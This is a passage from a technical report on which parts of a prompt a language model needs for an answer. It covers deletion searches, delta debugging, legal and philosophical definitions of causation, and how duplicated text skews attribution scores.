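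Greedy deletion instead starts with the full context and tries deleting each piece once. If the model still gives the same answer, the piece stays out for the rest of the search, whereas leave-one-out would put it back before trying the next one. In the table, a set passes if the model gives "March" a probability of at least 0.8 from that set alone.

| Piece tried | What remains without it | Probability of "March" | Decision |
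|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, C1, C2, E | 0.9 | delete A1 |
| A2 | C1, C2, E | 0.1 | keep A2 |
| C1 | A2, C2, E | 0.9 | delete C1 |
| C2 | A2, E | 0.1 | keep C2 |
| E | A2, C2 | 0.9 | delete E |

After five runs, the search returns {A2, C2}. If it tries the pieces in the reverse order, it returns {A1, C1}. Trying A1 before A2 and C2 before C1 gives {A2, C1}, and the remaining combination gives {A1, C2}. From each pair of copies, the search keeps whichever one it tries last. All four results are minimal and give the same probability, so which one the experimenter sees depends only on the order of deletion. Deleting the lowest-scoring pieces first doesn't help, because the ablation methods described earlier give all four relevant pieces the same score.

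### Sufficient Input Subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early and more thorough form of greedy deletion, called Sufficient Input Subsets, and applied it to classifiers of text, images and DNA. The method needs a threshold that the model's output must reach. Applied to pieces of context, it has three steps.

1. Try deleting each remaining piece, and delete the one whose loss lowers the probability least. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
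2. Starting from an empty context, put the pieces back in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. These pieces form the first sufficient subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat both steps on the remaining pieces. Stop when all the remaining pieces together no longer reach the threshold.

The first step keeps deleting text after the probability falls below the threshold because the probability can rise again. Suppose someone asks when an office opened, and the context has three sentences: "The office opened in March", "The office opened in June" and "The previous sentence is wrong". A model given all three should answer "March". Deleting the second sentence makes the third contradict the first, deleting the third leaves two conflicting dates, and deleting the first leaves only a date that the text retracts. Simple greedy deletion would therefore keep all three, even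 though the first is enough on its own. Carter and colleagues' method can find it by deleting the third sentence, which temporarily lowers the probability, and then the second.

A set that fails when any one piece is deleted can still contain a smaller passing set, unless the keep test is monotone, meaning that adding pieces to a passing set never makes it fail. *SkillReducer* (2026), a method for shortening the descriptions that help an AI agent choose among its skills, assumes a monotone test when describing its search. This assumption is doubtful for language models because added text can mislead them.

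In the Orlo example, with ties broken in the order of the list, the method first returns {A2, C2} and then {A1, C1}. It then stops because E alone isn't enough to produce the answer. The result shows that the context contains the answer twice, which a single greedy deletion can't show. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate sets of words that were each enough for the classifier to predict a high rating for aroma.

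However, the subsets can't share members, so the list of alternatives may be incomplete. The method never reports {A1, C2} or {A2, C1}. If the context contained A1, C1 and C2 but not A2, the method would return A1 with one of the Cs and stop, without indicating that the other C would have worked as well.

The method also needs many runs. For 50 pieces, the first step takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 runs, compared with 50 for a single pass of greedy deletion. Some of those runs give the model only one or two pieces, and it may behave oddly on such short inputs.

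### Deleting whole blocks

If only a few pieces of a long context matter, deleting large blocks is faster than deleting one piece at a time. The usual algorithm for this is delta debugging, which comes from software testing. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* uses it to shorten inputs that crash a program, checking that each shorter input still causes the crash. The same algorithm can shorten a context, with the check being whether the model still produces its original answer.

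1. Split the context into two parts and test each part alone. If one passes, discard the other and start again with the part that passed.
2. If neither passes, split the context into smaller parts. Test each part alone, and then test the context with each part deleted.
3. Whenever a smaller context passes, continue from there. Stop when the parts are single pieces and no deletion succeeds.

Printing an 896-line page crashed the Mozilla browser. Delta debugging reduced the page to one line in 57 runs, and then to the tag `<SELECT>`. The page contained several such tags, but the algorithm returned only one, just as it would return only one of the four sets in the Orlo example. Zeller suggests running the algorithm again on the rest of the input to look for other causes, much as Carter and colleagues do in their third step.

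For an input of n pieces, delta debugging needs at most n² + 3n runs, and in the best case about 2 log₂ n. With 1,000 pieces, that is about a million runs at worst and about 20 at best. The number of runs depends heavily on where the relevant pieces are. In the Orlo example, if the first split puts both As in one half and both Cs in the other, delta debugging takes 12 different runs to find a pair, more than twice as many as greedy deletion. If A1 and C1 make up the first half, it takes three.

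How much of the context is enough also depends on how strict the test is. Zeller's team crashed a Unix formatting program by feeding it 10,000 random characters. When any crash counted, three characters were enough. When the program had to crash at the same point in its code as it did originally, the minimal input had 393 characters. Similarly, requiring a language model to repeat its exact wording usually preserves more of the context than requiring it to name the same month.

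### Which code does a model need to fix a bug?

In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) used delta debugging to find how much code a model needs to repair software. A retrieval system collects code that may be relevant to a bug report, and the model writes a patch. They call a context sufficient if the model can use it, together with the bug report and the location of the fault, to write a patch that passes the project's tests. The patch doesn't have to match the model's original answer. They look for sufficient contexts that are 1-minimal, which is the delta-debugging term for what this report calls minimal. They note that such contexts aren't unique, because either of two helper functions may be enough for a correct patch.

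Deletion has to start from a context that works, and the full context often doesn't, either because the bug is too hard or because irrelevant code distracts the model. The procedure therefore begins with a genetic search, which tries many selections of files and functions, recombines and randomly alters the more promising ones, and stops at the first that leads to a working patch. Delta debugging then shrinks that selection by deleting whole files, then functions, then blocks of statements, leaving a short note of how many lines are missing in place of each deletion. To decide what to delete first, the procedure uses the developers' fix and the code that the failing tests run, so it works only on bugs that people have already solved. The model writes several patches for each context, and the context passes if at least half of them work.

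Jia and colleagues sampled 10,000 bugs and found a sufficient context for 3,157 of them. These contexts started with 49.6 segments of code on average, and the minimal sufficient sets had 4.15, or 8.4%. The share of segments needed was above 11% for contexts of up to 20 segments and below 2% for those with more than 200. Without the genetic search, they found minimal sets for 52.7% fewer bugs.

They then trained a small model, SWEzze, to recognise the segments that belong to minimal sets, so that it could shorten the context for new bugs without a search. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 500, that three larger models fixed.

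| Supporting code in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved code | 239 | 200 | 266 |
| About a sixth, chosen by SWEzze | 261 | 210 | 289 |
| None | 231 | 193 | 262 |

The shortened context did best, but the last row shows that the models fixed nearly as many bugs with only the bug report and the location of the fault as with all the retrieved code. For many bugs, then, the smallest sufficient set of supporting code is probably empty. Delta debugging assumes that the empty input fails the test. Where that is false, it can return a segment that the model never needed.

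One of these bugs shows that the keep test isn't monotone in practice. The model fixed the bug when given all the supporting code and when given none, but failed when two other compression tools left little more than a single function. A condition in that function led the model to add an unnecessary restriction to the patch.

### Minimal sets that pass by luck or fit only one model

A search runs the keep test many times, so an insufficient set may pass by luck. Suppose the search tries 20 insufficient sets, each of which produces the original answer in 30% of runs. Requiring two successes in a row lowers each set's chance of passing to 9%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is still about 85%. If one does, the search deletes something needed for the answer and continues from there. Testing the final set again with fresh runs can reveal the mistake.

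In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied delta debugging to a 1,749-character block of worked examples that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A shorter version passed only if the model reproduced its original output on two test requests and did so again when they repeated the test. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, the search removed an average of 65.3% of the characters (range 38.4% to 87.3%). They then ran each model ten times on its own shortened examples. Even at the lower-randomness setting, two of the six models didn't reproduce the original output every time.

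Alfageeh and colleagues also gave each model the examples that the search had shortened for the other five. At the same setting, only 8 of the 30 combinations matched the original output completely, and another 8 produced no valid output at all. The examples shortened for one Qwen model worked for none of the others. Versions that kept more text generally transferred better. A minimal set found with one model may therefore not be enough for another.

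### How much can go without making answers worse?

In an early experiment of this kind, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who developed ContextCite, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer 1,000 questions from each of two data sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, in 2024. They ranked the sentences of each context with 256 runs, kept only those with the highest scores, and had the model answer again. The new answers overlapped more with the correct ones than the answers from the full context did.

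For Natural Questions, they kept between 8 and 128 sentences. The articles averaged 103 sentences, so keeping 128 left many of them uncut. For HotpotQA, they chose between 2 and 16 sentences but kept the whole of every document containing one of them, so the model saw more text than the chosen sentences. As in the HotpotQA experiment with AT2, they measured whether the model's answer matched the correct answer, not its original one. Pruning saved no computation, because the ranking required a full answer and 256 further runs.

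In a chatbot conversation, the context also includes the model's own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four models answer later messages in real conversations, using either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 compared the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers as good as the full history did, with about an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and deleting the entire history lowered it substantially.

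One reason is that 36.4% of later messages didn't depend on anything earlier in the conversation. Another is that old replies can do harm. In 14.3% of 729 replies, GPT-5.2 carried over a mistake or habit from an earlier reply, such as a setting from one piece of code that didn't belong in the next. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases with the old replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them. Some might have disappeared in any second run, but probably not all.

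This is a looser standard than the keep test, because two different answers can be equally good. A summary is also new text, so it isn't a subset of the original pieces. Much less of the context can be removed if the loss on individual messages matters. A filter that decided for each message whether to drop the old replies preserved over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

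### Enough for which question?

A set that is sufficient for one answer to one question may be useless for anything else. In the Orlo example, every search described above deletes E, but if the user next asks when Halden opened its Lisbon office, E is the only piece that contains the answer.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Agents and assistants often shorten their context to save space, usually when only the current question is available. Yao and colleagues took 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a data set with several questions about each text, and treated the first question as the current one. They asked OpenAI's gpt-6-luna whether each sentence was needed for that question, kept the sentences it gave the highest probability of being needed, and compared them with a random selection of the same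 length.

When a quarter of the text was kept, sentences chosen for the current question gave accuracy on that question 11.4 percentage points higher than a random selection did. On later questions, the chosen sentences did no better than the random ones, with a difference of −0.4 points (95% interval from −1.5 to 0.6).

One paragraph had seven sentences about the poet Pushkin. The current question was whether he was a published author with a reputation in Russian literature, and the method kept the first two sentences, which answer it. A later question was what happened to him in 1820. The model's probability for the correct answer was 0.99 with the full paragraph but 0.00 with only the two kept sentences. It was 1.00 with a random selection that happened to include the sentence about his transfer from the capital.

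The average combines two opposite effects: later questions that shared evidence with the current one gained 4.3 points, while those with separate evidence lost 2.9. When space is limited, keeping more evidence for one question leaves less room for the others. A random quarter of the text contains, on average, a quarter of the evidence for any question. The chosen sentences contained half of the evidence for the current question but only 18% of the evidence for questions that shared none of it.

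The result therefore depends on how much the questions have in common. In recordings of customer-service agents, later steps needed exact order or product numbers. Selecting for the current step beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later steps because it kept the required number more often. On the FEVER fact-checking data, selection's apparent advantage on later claims disappeared when Yao and colleagues scored the answers by what the remaining text supported, so the model had often given the right label without the evidence for it.

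Shortening the text without using a question worked better on MultiRC. LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words, beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on later questions with the same number of tokens. It mostly drops words such as "the" and "of", so it kept 48% of the meaningful words in the evidence, compared with 26% for random deletion. It had no clear advantage over random deletion on the customer-service recordings, where exact numbers matter.

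A context that has to serve several questions must contain a sufficient set for each of them. {A1, C1, E} is enough for the questions about Orlo and Halden, but no two pieces are enough. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set among the worked examples available for a system's prompts. They compared examples in pairs and dropped one if the model could solve it after seeing the other. This shrank the collections by a little over 20% while performance stayed about the same. Searches for a single task achieved much larger reductions.

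## Why can a set be sufficient when nothing in it is needed?

{A1, C1} passes the keep test, yet the probability of "March" stays at 0.9 if an experimenter deletes A1, C1 or both. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, which means that more causes are present than the effect requires. They have long disagreed about whether each surplus one still counts as a cause, and A1 is a cause under some of their definitions but not others.

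### The "but for" test

Under the usual legal test, a condition caused an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. This is the removal test applied to one event. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe the standard case in which it fails. Two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Removing either fire alone would not have saved the house, so by this test neither fire caused the damage. In the Orlo example, every piece fails the test, so the test can't distinguish A1 from the distractor E.

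Some lawyers defend the test by describing the effect in more detail. They argue that the house burned down leaving a particular pattern of debris, and that perhaps this pattern required both fires. Wright and Puppe object that anything can be made a cause if the effect is described in enough detail. If the description of a death mentions that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for the death as described. The same objection applies to fixed-response scoring. If the effect to explain is "March" with a probability of exactly 0.9, every sentence in the prompt, including E, is probably necessary in a real model, because almost any deletion shifts the probability slightly.

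Another fix is to remove the competing causes together. A rule from German criminal law counts each condition in a group as a cause if the effect survives the removal of any one of them but not the removal of all. A1 and A2 satisfy this rule. But so do A1, A2 and E, since deleting any one of them leaves the answer intact and deleting all three destroys it. The rule then counts E as a cause too. Any test that removes pieces in groups needs a further condition to exclude members that contribute nothing.

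### Being part of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, described a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. He suggested the experts mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. He called this an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

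More formally, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. For A1, X is "C1 or C2" and Y is "A2 and (C1 or C2)", so A1 is an INUS condition of "March". Necessity and sufficiency here are relative to a causal field, Mackie's term for the background the investigator takes for granted. In a keep test, the field includes the question and anything else that stays in the prompt throughout.

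But for Mackie, being an INUS condition isn't enough to be the cause. When people say that A caused P, they usually also imply that no other sufficient condition was present. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets this requirement, and only "one bullet or the other" was necessary for his death. By the same reasoning, A1 didn't cause "March", because {A2, C1} was also in the context. Mackie thought ordinary usage was unsettled in such cases and that people were free to adopt a rule counting both bullets as causes.

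Wright (1985) adopted such a rule in *Causation in Tort Law*, building on work by the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) and the whole set was present. {A1, C1} was present and sufficient, and it wouldn't have been sufficient without A1, so A1 is a cause even though A2 was also present. E isn't a cause, because every sufficient set that contains E is still sufficient without it.

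The NESS test also covers causes that are neither necessary nor enough by themselves. Wright and Puppe give the example of a motion that needs two votes and gets three. Each vote is a cause because it and one other vote are just enough to pass the motion. Similarly, if a model repeated a surprising claim only when at least two documents in its context contained it, and three did, each of the three would be a cause of the model's answer.

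Wright and Puppe disagree about a related case. Suppose the motion needs 20 votes, and one shareholder casts 20 in favour while another casts 10. Wright counts the smaller shareholder as a cause, because their 10 votes plus 10 of the larger shareholder's would have been enough. Puppe doesn't, because the larger shareholder's 20 votes were enough by themselves.

Whether C1 looks redundant or irrelevant also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the context. Suppose the context contains only C1 and a longer sentence, D: "Venn, which owns Orlo, opened its Lisbon office in March." If the experimenter keeps D whole, it is sufficient alone, and C1 belongs to no minimal sufficient set. If the experimenter splits D into its two clauses, C1 and the clause about ownership form a minimal sufficient set, so C1 counts as a cause.

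### Testing a cause under changed circumstances

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea of counterfactual dependence but allow the test to take place under altered circumstances. Their definition describes a situation by variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Simplified slightly, X caused an effect if three conditions hold:

1. X and the effect both happened.
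2. One can change some other variables so that the effect depends on X, and these changes don't prevent the effect as long as X stays in place.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would burn it all down. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the forest would have burned with the first match but not without it. So the first match was a cause, and by symmetry so was the second. To test A1 in the same way, we delete A2. The answer survives that deletion, but deleting A1 as well lowers the answer's probability to 0.1, so A1 caused "March". No such change makes the answer depend on E. The third condition removes idle members, which the German rule couldn't do.

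Allowing changed circumstances can also count too many things as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we may imagine that Suzy didn't throw, then whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw, which nobody would call the cause. The earlier definition avoids this result by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle and restricting which changes are allowed. Halpern's modified definition is simpler and allows other variables to be held only at their actual values.

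Under the modified definition, A1 alone is not a cause, because A2 was in the context and has to stay there. The set {A1, A2} is a cause, and A1 is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two older ones.

The Suzy and Billy example also shows why deletions can't reveal which copy a model used. The model may have combined A1 and A2, like the merging fires, or it may have taken the owner's name from A1 without using A2, just as Billy's rock played no part in breaking the bottle. Distinguishing these cases requires a variable, measured inside the model, that shows which sentence it used. An experimenter could then hold "the model doesn't use A2" at its actual value while deleting A1. If the answer disappeared, A1 alone would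 be a cause even under Halpern's stricter definition.

Researchers haven't agreed on one definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) considers twelve formal definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's, and calls the Halpern–Pearl family by far the most influential. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

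#### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions determine whether something is a cause, but not to what degree. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of X as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on X. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1, because changing it alone would reverse the result. In an 11–0 win, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. A1 becomes decisive once A2 is deleted, so its responsibility is 1/2.

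*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes responsibility as a measure of a cause's "degree of necessity". It reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants judged how responsible each player was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did. This is evidence about how people assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that the measure is right for a language model.

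A person who adds a sentence to a database may not know whether a copy is already there. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a measure called the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the person considers possible. If someone adds A1 and thinks there is an even chance that one copy already exists, the degree of blame for the answer is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75.

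| Definition | Verdict on A1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | A2 can replace it |
| INUS condition | yes, it is one | {A1, C1} is sufficient only with A1 |
| Mackie's full account of "A caused P" | not the cause | {A2, C1} was also present |
| NESS test | a cause | {A1, C1} was present and needs A1 |
| Halpern and Pearl | a cause | the answer depends on A1 once A2 is gone |
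| Halpern's modified version | part of a cause | {A1, A2} is the cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | one other deletion makes it decisive |

### Which removals destroy the answer

The definitions that count A1 as a cause use the sufficient sets it belongs to, while Halpern's modified version uses a set whose removal destroys the answer. If the keep test is monotone, meaning that adding pieces never destroys the answer, then removing a set R destroys the answer exactly when R contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Such an R is called a hitting set.

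The proof has two halves:

- Suppose R misses some minimal sufficient set completely. That set is still in the context after the removal. It is enough for the answer, and the other remaining pieces can't destroy the answer, so the answer survives.
- Suppose the answer survives the removal of R. Then the remaining pieces are sufficient. Keep deleting single pieces from them as long as the answer survives. This ends with a minimal sufficient set that contains nothing from R. So if R has a member in every minimal sufficient set, the answer can't survive.

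The Orlo example has these two families of sets:

| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets whose removal destroys the answer |
|---|---|
| {A1, C1}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C1}, {A2, C2} | {A1, A2}, {C1, C2} |

Removing {A1, C1} doesn't destroy the answer, because {A2, C2} remains and is sufficient. Removing {A1, A2} destroys it because each of the four sufficient pairs contains an A. Conversely, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one member of every set in the right-hand column. If the only variables are the pieces and the answer, the right-hand column also lists exactly the causes under Halpern's modified definition.

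A single piece is necessary only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Mackie gives an example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured and can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the loss of his batting or the dropped catch would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was, because it led to both. Similarly, if the Orlo context contained A1, C1 and C2 but not A2, the minimal sufficient sets would be {A1, C1} and {A1, C2}, so A1 would be necessary but C1 wouldn't. Deleting {A1, C1} would destroy the answer, but so would deleting A1 alone, so passing the removal test as a pair doesn't show that both members matter.

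Repeating facts in the context quickly increases the number of minimal sufficient sets. If an answer requires three facts and the context states each of them in five separate sentences, there are 5³ = 125 minimal sufficient sets, but only three minimal sets whose removal destroys the answer, each made up of all five copies of one fact. An experimenter could delete four copies of every fact, or 12 of the 15 sentences, and still get the answer. When an answer survives a removal test, the remaining context may contain just one copy of each fact.

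#### When an added piece can destroy the answer

The first half of the proof fails if the remaining pieces can contradict the sufficient set. In the earlier example, where one sentence retracts a false June date, the sentence giving March is sufficient by itself. But deleting the retraction from the full context may change the answer, even though the March sentence remains. A piece can therefore be necessary in the full context but missing from a sufficient set.

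Similarly, a model fixed the software bug when it had all of the supporting code or none of it, but not when it had little more than a single function. Some removals prevented the fix even though the empty set was sufficient.

The second half of the proof doesn't require a monotone test. Removing at least one part from every minimal sufficient set always destroys the answer, but if the test isn't monotone, other removals may destroy it too. So if deleting text from a context with conflicting statements destroys the answer, an experimenter can't conclude that the deleted text contained part of the evidence. It may have contained the correction that made the rest of the text consistent.

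### What copies do to a ranking

Suppose only one sentence in the Orlo context, C1, gives the month, and the number of sentences giving the owner varies. The table shows the score of each ownership sentence. For the first three methods, the score is a change in probability.

| Ownership sentences | Leave-one-out | Linear surrogate | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
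| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 1/5 |

The leave-one-out score of each ownership sentence falls to zero when the first copy is added and stays there as more are added. The surrogate and the Shapley value divide credit among the ownership sentences, but with five of them the total credit for the fact is also lower. The Shapley values of the ownership sentences add up to 0.4 when there is one, 0.27 when there are two and 0.13 when there are five, while C1's value rises from 0.4 to 0.67. In a random order of five ownership sentences and one C1, at least one ownership sentence usually comes before C1, so C1 is usually the piece that completes the answer.

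This is a problem for keep tests because each sentence stating a fact ranks lower the more often the context repeats that fact, even though the answer still requires it. When scores are as low as 0.027, a little sampling noise could rank E above all five ownership sentences. The top-2 set would then be C1 and E, which don't identify Orlo's owner.

Responsibility falls more slowly and doesn't lower the score of the whole fact in this way. Unlike copies, facts that work together don't lower each other's responsibility. If the context contains only A1 and C1, each has a responsibility of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each half of the gain. Responsibilities therefore don't add up to the total effect, and they aren't meant to.

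### Duplicating pieces while the answer stays the same

Sengupta and colleagues wanted a score that doesn't reward repetition. The measure mentioned earlier, the information a piece provides beyond all the others, is the basis of their RISE score (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). Formally it is a conditional mutual information, written I, which they divide by its sum over all the pieces:

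RISE(i) = I(piece i; output | all other pieces) / sum of the same quantity over all pieces.

To test it, they added duplicates and paraphrases to prompts, or made passages overlap and changed their order, and scored the explanations only if the model's output stayed the same. They argue that any change in the scores would then reflect instability in the explanation, not a change in the model's behaviour. They took questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, and tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and another open model.

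One test compared RISE with attention weights and with perturbation, which removes or masks pieces. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between rankings, top-5 overlap is how closely the rankings agree on the five highest-ranked pieces, and "Dup-Split" measures how much the credit splits when pieces are duplicated.

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Top-5 overlap (higher is better) | Dup-Split (lower is better) |
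|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the other methods. These numbers support that conclusion only for the comparison with perturbation, because attention has a lower Dup-Split than RISE. RISE also has the least stable rankings, which Sengupta and colleagues regard as intended because the score moves credit away from repeated text.

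The second test used 30 GPT-2 prompts with overlapping passages. Attention split credit heavily among the overlapping passages (0.84 on an index where lower is better), while RISE hardly did (0.014). Deleting the pieces that RISE ranked highest also reduced the answer's likelihood more than deleting those it ranked lowest, by an average of 3.79. For attention the average gap was −3.15, meaning that deleting its lowest-ranked pieces reduced the likelihood more. But leave-one-out had exactly the same averages and standard deviations as RISE on both measures, so this test gives no evidence that RISE improves on it. For a single fixed context, the two methods measure almost the same thing, which is what a piece adds when everything else is present.

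RISE also has leave-one-out's problem with copies. In a context with A1, A2 and C1, each ownership sentence adds nothing when the other is present, so both score zero and C1 gets all the credit. Someone reading the scores would think the answer came from C1 alone. If C2 is also present, every piece scores zero.

The paper's theory is inconsistent on this point. Sengupta and colleagues state that two exact copies both score zero, and also that adding a redundant piece doesn't change the original pieces' scores. These claims can't both be true if the added piece is an exact copy of a piece that had a positive score.

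In one example, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the question, because the model couldn't continue sensibly without it. A lighter version of RISE gave the question almost nothing and divided the credit among the system instructions and three context passages. Sengupta and colleagues see this as an advantage, but a model usually does need the question. The RISE formula should also give the question a high score, unless the rest of the prompt reveals what the question is. Most context attribution methods avoid the problem by keeping the question in every run.

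The duplication test checks whether a score changes when a sentence is repeated, but it is harder to say whether the score should change. Adding A2 leaves the answer the same but changes what it depends on, because deleting A1 used to change the answer and no longer does. A score that measures the effect of deleting A1 should therefore fall to zero. Calling that score unstable assumes that it should measure something else.

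### How much credit should each copy get?

Dividing the credit makes sense when the amount to share is fixed, such as a payment to publishers whose pages supplied an answer. If two publishers state the same fact, paying both in full would cost twice what the fact was worth, and paying neither would be unfair. But equal shares per page can reward copying. Suppose two publishers have one page each, and either page is enough for an answer worth 0.8. Each publisher's Shapley value is 0.4. If one of them posts a second copy and both copies end up in the context, that publisher's share rises to 0.53, two thirds of the total, and the other's falls to 0.27.

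The NESS test gives every copy full credit. This makes sense in law, because if two people each start a fire that would have destroyed the house, a rule that requires necessity lets both escape liability. For language models, the closest case is tracing a false statement. Someone cleaning a database needs to find every document that could make the model repeat the error, even if several documents contain the same text. But five copies of one fact can fill all the top places in a ranking and leave no room for the second fact. Sengupta and colleagues also warn that giving every copy full credit can make one duplicated text look like several independent sources that agree, and that an attacker could repeat a malicious instruction to make it look legitimate.

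For a short prompt or a list of citations, one copy of each fact is usually enough. {A1, C1} contains all the evidence a reader needs, and A2 would take up space without adding information. But choosing A1 over A2 is only a convention unless evidence from inside the model shows that it used A1 and not A2. An explanation that names only A1 should at least mention that A2 would have worked as well.

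Scoring facts is often better than scoring sentences. Sengupta and colleagues define a version of RISE for groups of pieces, and leave-one-out also works on groups. Deleting {A1, A2} lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and so does deleting {C1, C2}, so both facts get high scores however many copies each has. However, the experimenter has to know which pieces are copies, and groups can overlap. If the Orlo context also contained D, which states both facts, the minimal sets whose removal destroys the answer would be {A1, A2, D} and {C1, C2, D}. Listing these sets is more informative than any score for D. The experimenter can delete either set to stop the model from answering "March", or keep one member of each to preserve the answer. Since D is in both sets, keeping D alone is enough.

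## Which further tests separate sufficiency from redundancy?

In the Orlo example, {A1, C1} gets the same keep-test result whether or not A2 and C2 are also in the original context. To detect those copies, an experimenter can do further runs that test the pieces the keep test left out, remove all copies of a fact at once, supply pieces separately, or change one copy so that it contradicts the other.

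### Running the remaining pieces alone

The easiest test to add is to run the model on everything the keep test left out. The removal test already uses this run, but here it serves as a keep test on the rest of the context. The table gives both results for five choices of pieces.

| Chosen set | Probability of "March" from that set | Probability from the rest | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, C1} | 0.9 | 0.9 | each part is enough without the other |
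| {A1, A2, C1} | 0.9 | 0.1 | the chosen set is enough and the rest isn't |
| {A1, A2} | 0.1 | 0.1 | the answer needs something from each part |
| {A1} | 0.1 | 0.9 | the rest is enough without A1 |
| {E} | 0.1 | 0.9 | the rest is enough without E |

Running the model on the rest of the context reveals that {A1, C1} has a substitute, which the keep test can't show. But A1 and the distractor E get identical results, so the two runs don't distinguish a redundant piece from an irrelevant one. They also miss partial redundancy. In the earlier variant with C2 but no A2, the model fails on the rest of the context, so {A1, C1} looks irreplaceable even though C1 has a copy. Deleting only C1 would reveal the copy.

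When a model gives the same answer without the top-ranked parts, it helps to check whether a reader could also work out the answer from what remains. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the words and grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting it makes two of the questions unanswerable. In a puzzle about Abawiri, one example can be deleted and the questions can still be answered, because others contain the same words and grammar. A model that still answered the two Pali questions correctly after the deletion must have guessed or known some Pali, whereas it could have worked out the Abawiri answers from the remaining examples.

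#### Three measures from CoverSynth

Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, use a keep test, a version of the run on the rest, and a check for surplus pieces. Their system writes questions for testing search tools on a company's documents and marks the evidence for each answer. A separate model, the reader, then tries to answer from selected text. The three measures are:

- Sufficiency: the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the marked evidence alone.
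- Uniqueness: among those questions, the share that it answers incorrectly from distractors alone. The distractors are the three unmarked passages with the greatest word overlap.
- Necessity: for the same questions, the share of marked pieces whose removal from the marked evidence makes the reader's answer wrong.

This "necessity" measures whether the marked set is minimal. It differs from the result of the removal test used so far, because the rest of the documents are absent from every run. In the Orlo example, suppose the marked evidence is {A1, C1} and the distractors are A2, C2 and E. Sufficiency and necessity are then 1 and uniqueness is 0, which correctly describes a minimal set with a substitute elsewhere. If the marked evidence is {A1, A2, C1}, uniqueness is 1, because C2 and E don't give the answer. Necessity is 1/3, because only C1 is indispensable within the set. Copies therefore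 lower uniqueness if they are outside the marked evidence and necessity if they are inside it.

Across five document collections, with Claude Opus 5 as the reader, sufficiency ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, uniqueness from 0.68 to 0.99, and necessity from 0.49 to 0.67. Uniqueness was lowest for a collection of legal files that repeat nearly identical text from client to client, which is expected if the measure detects copies.

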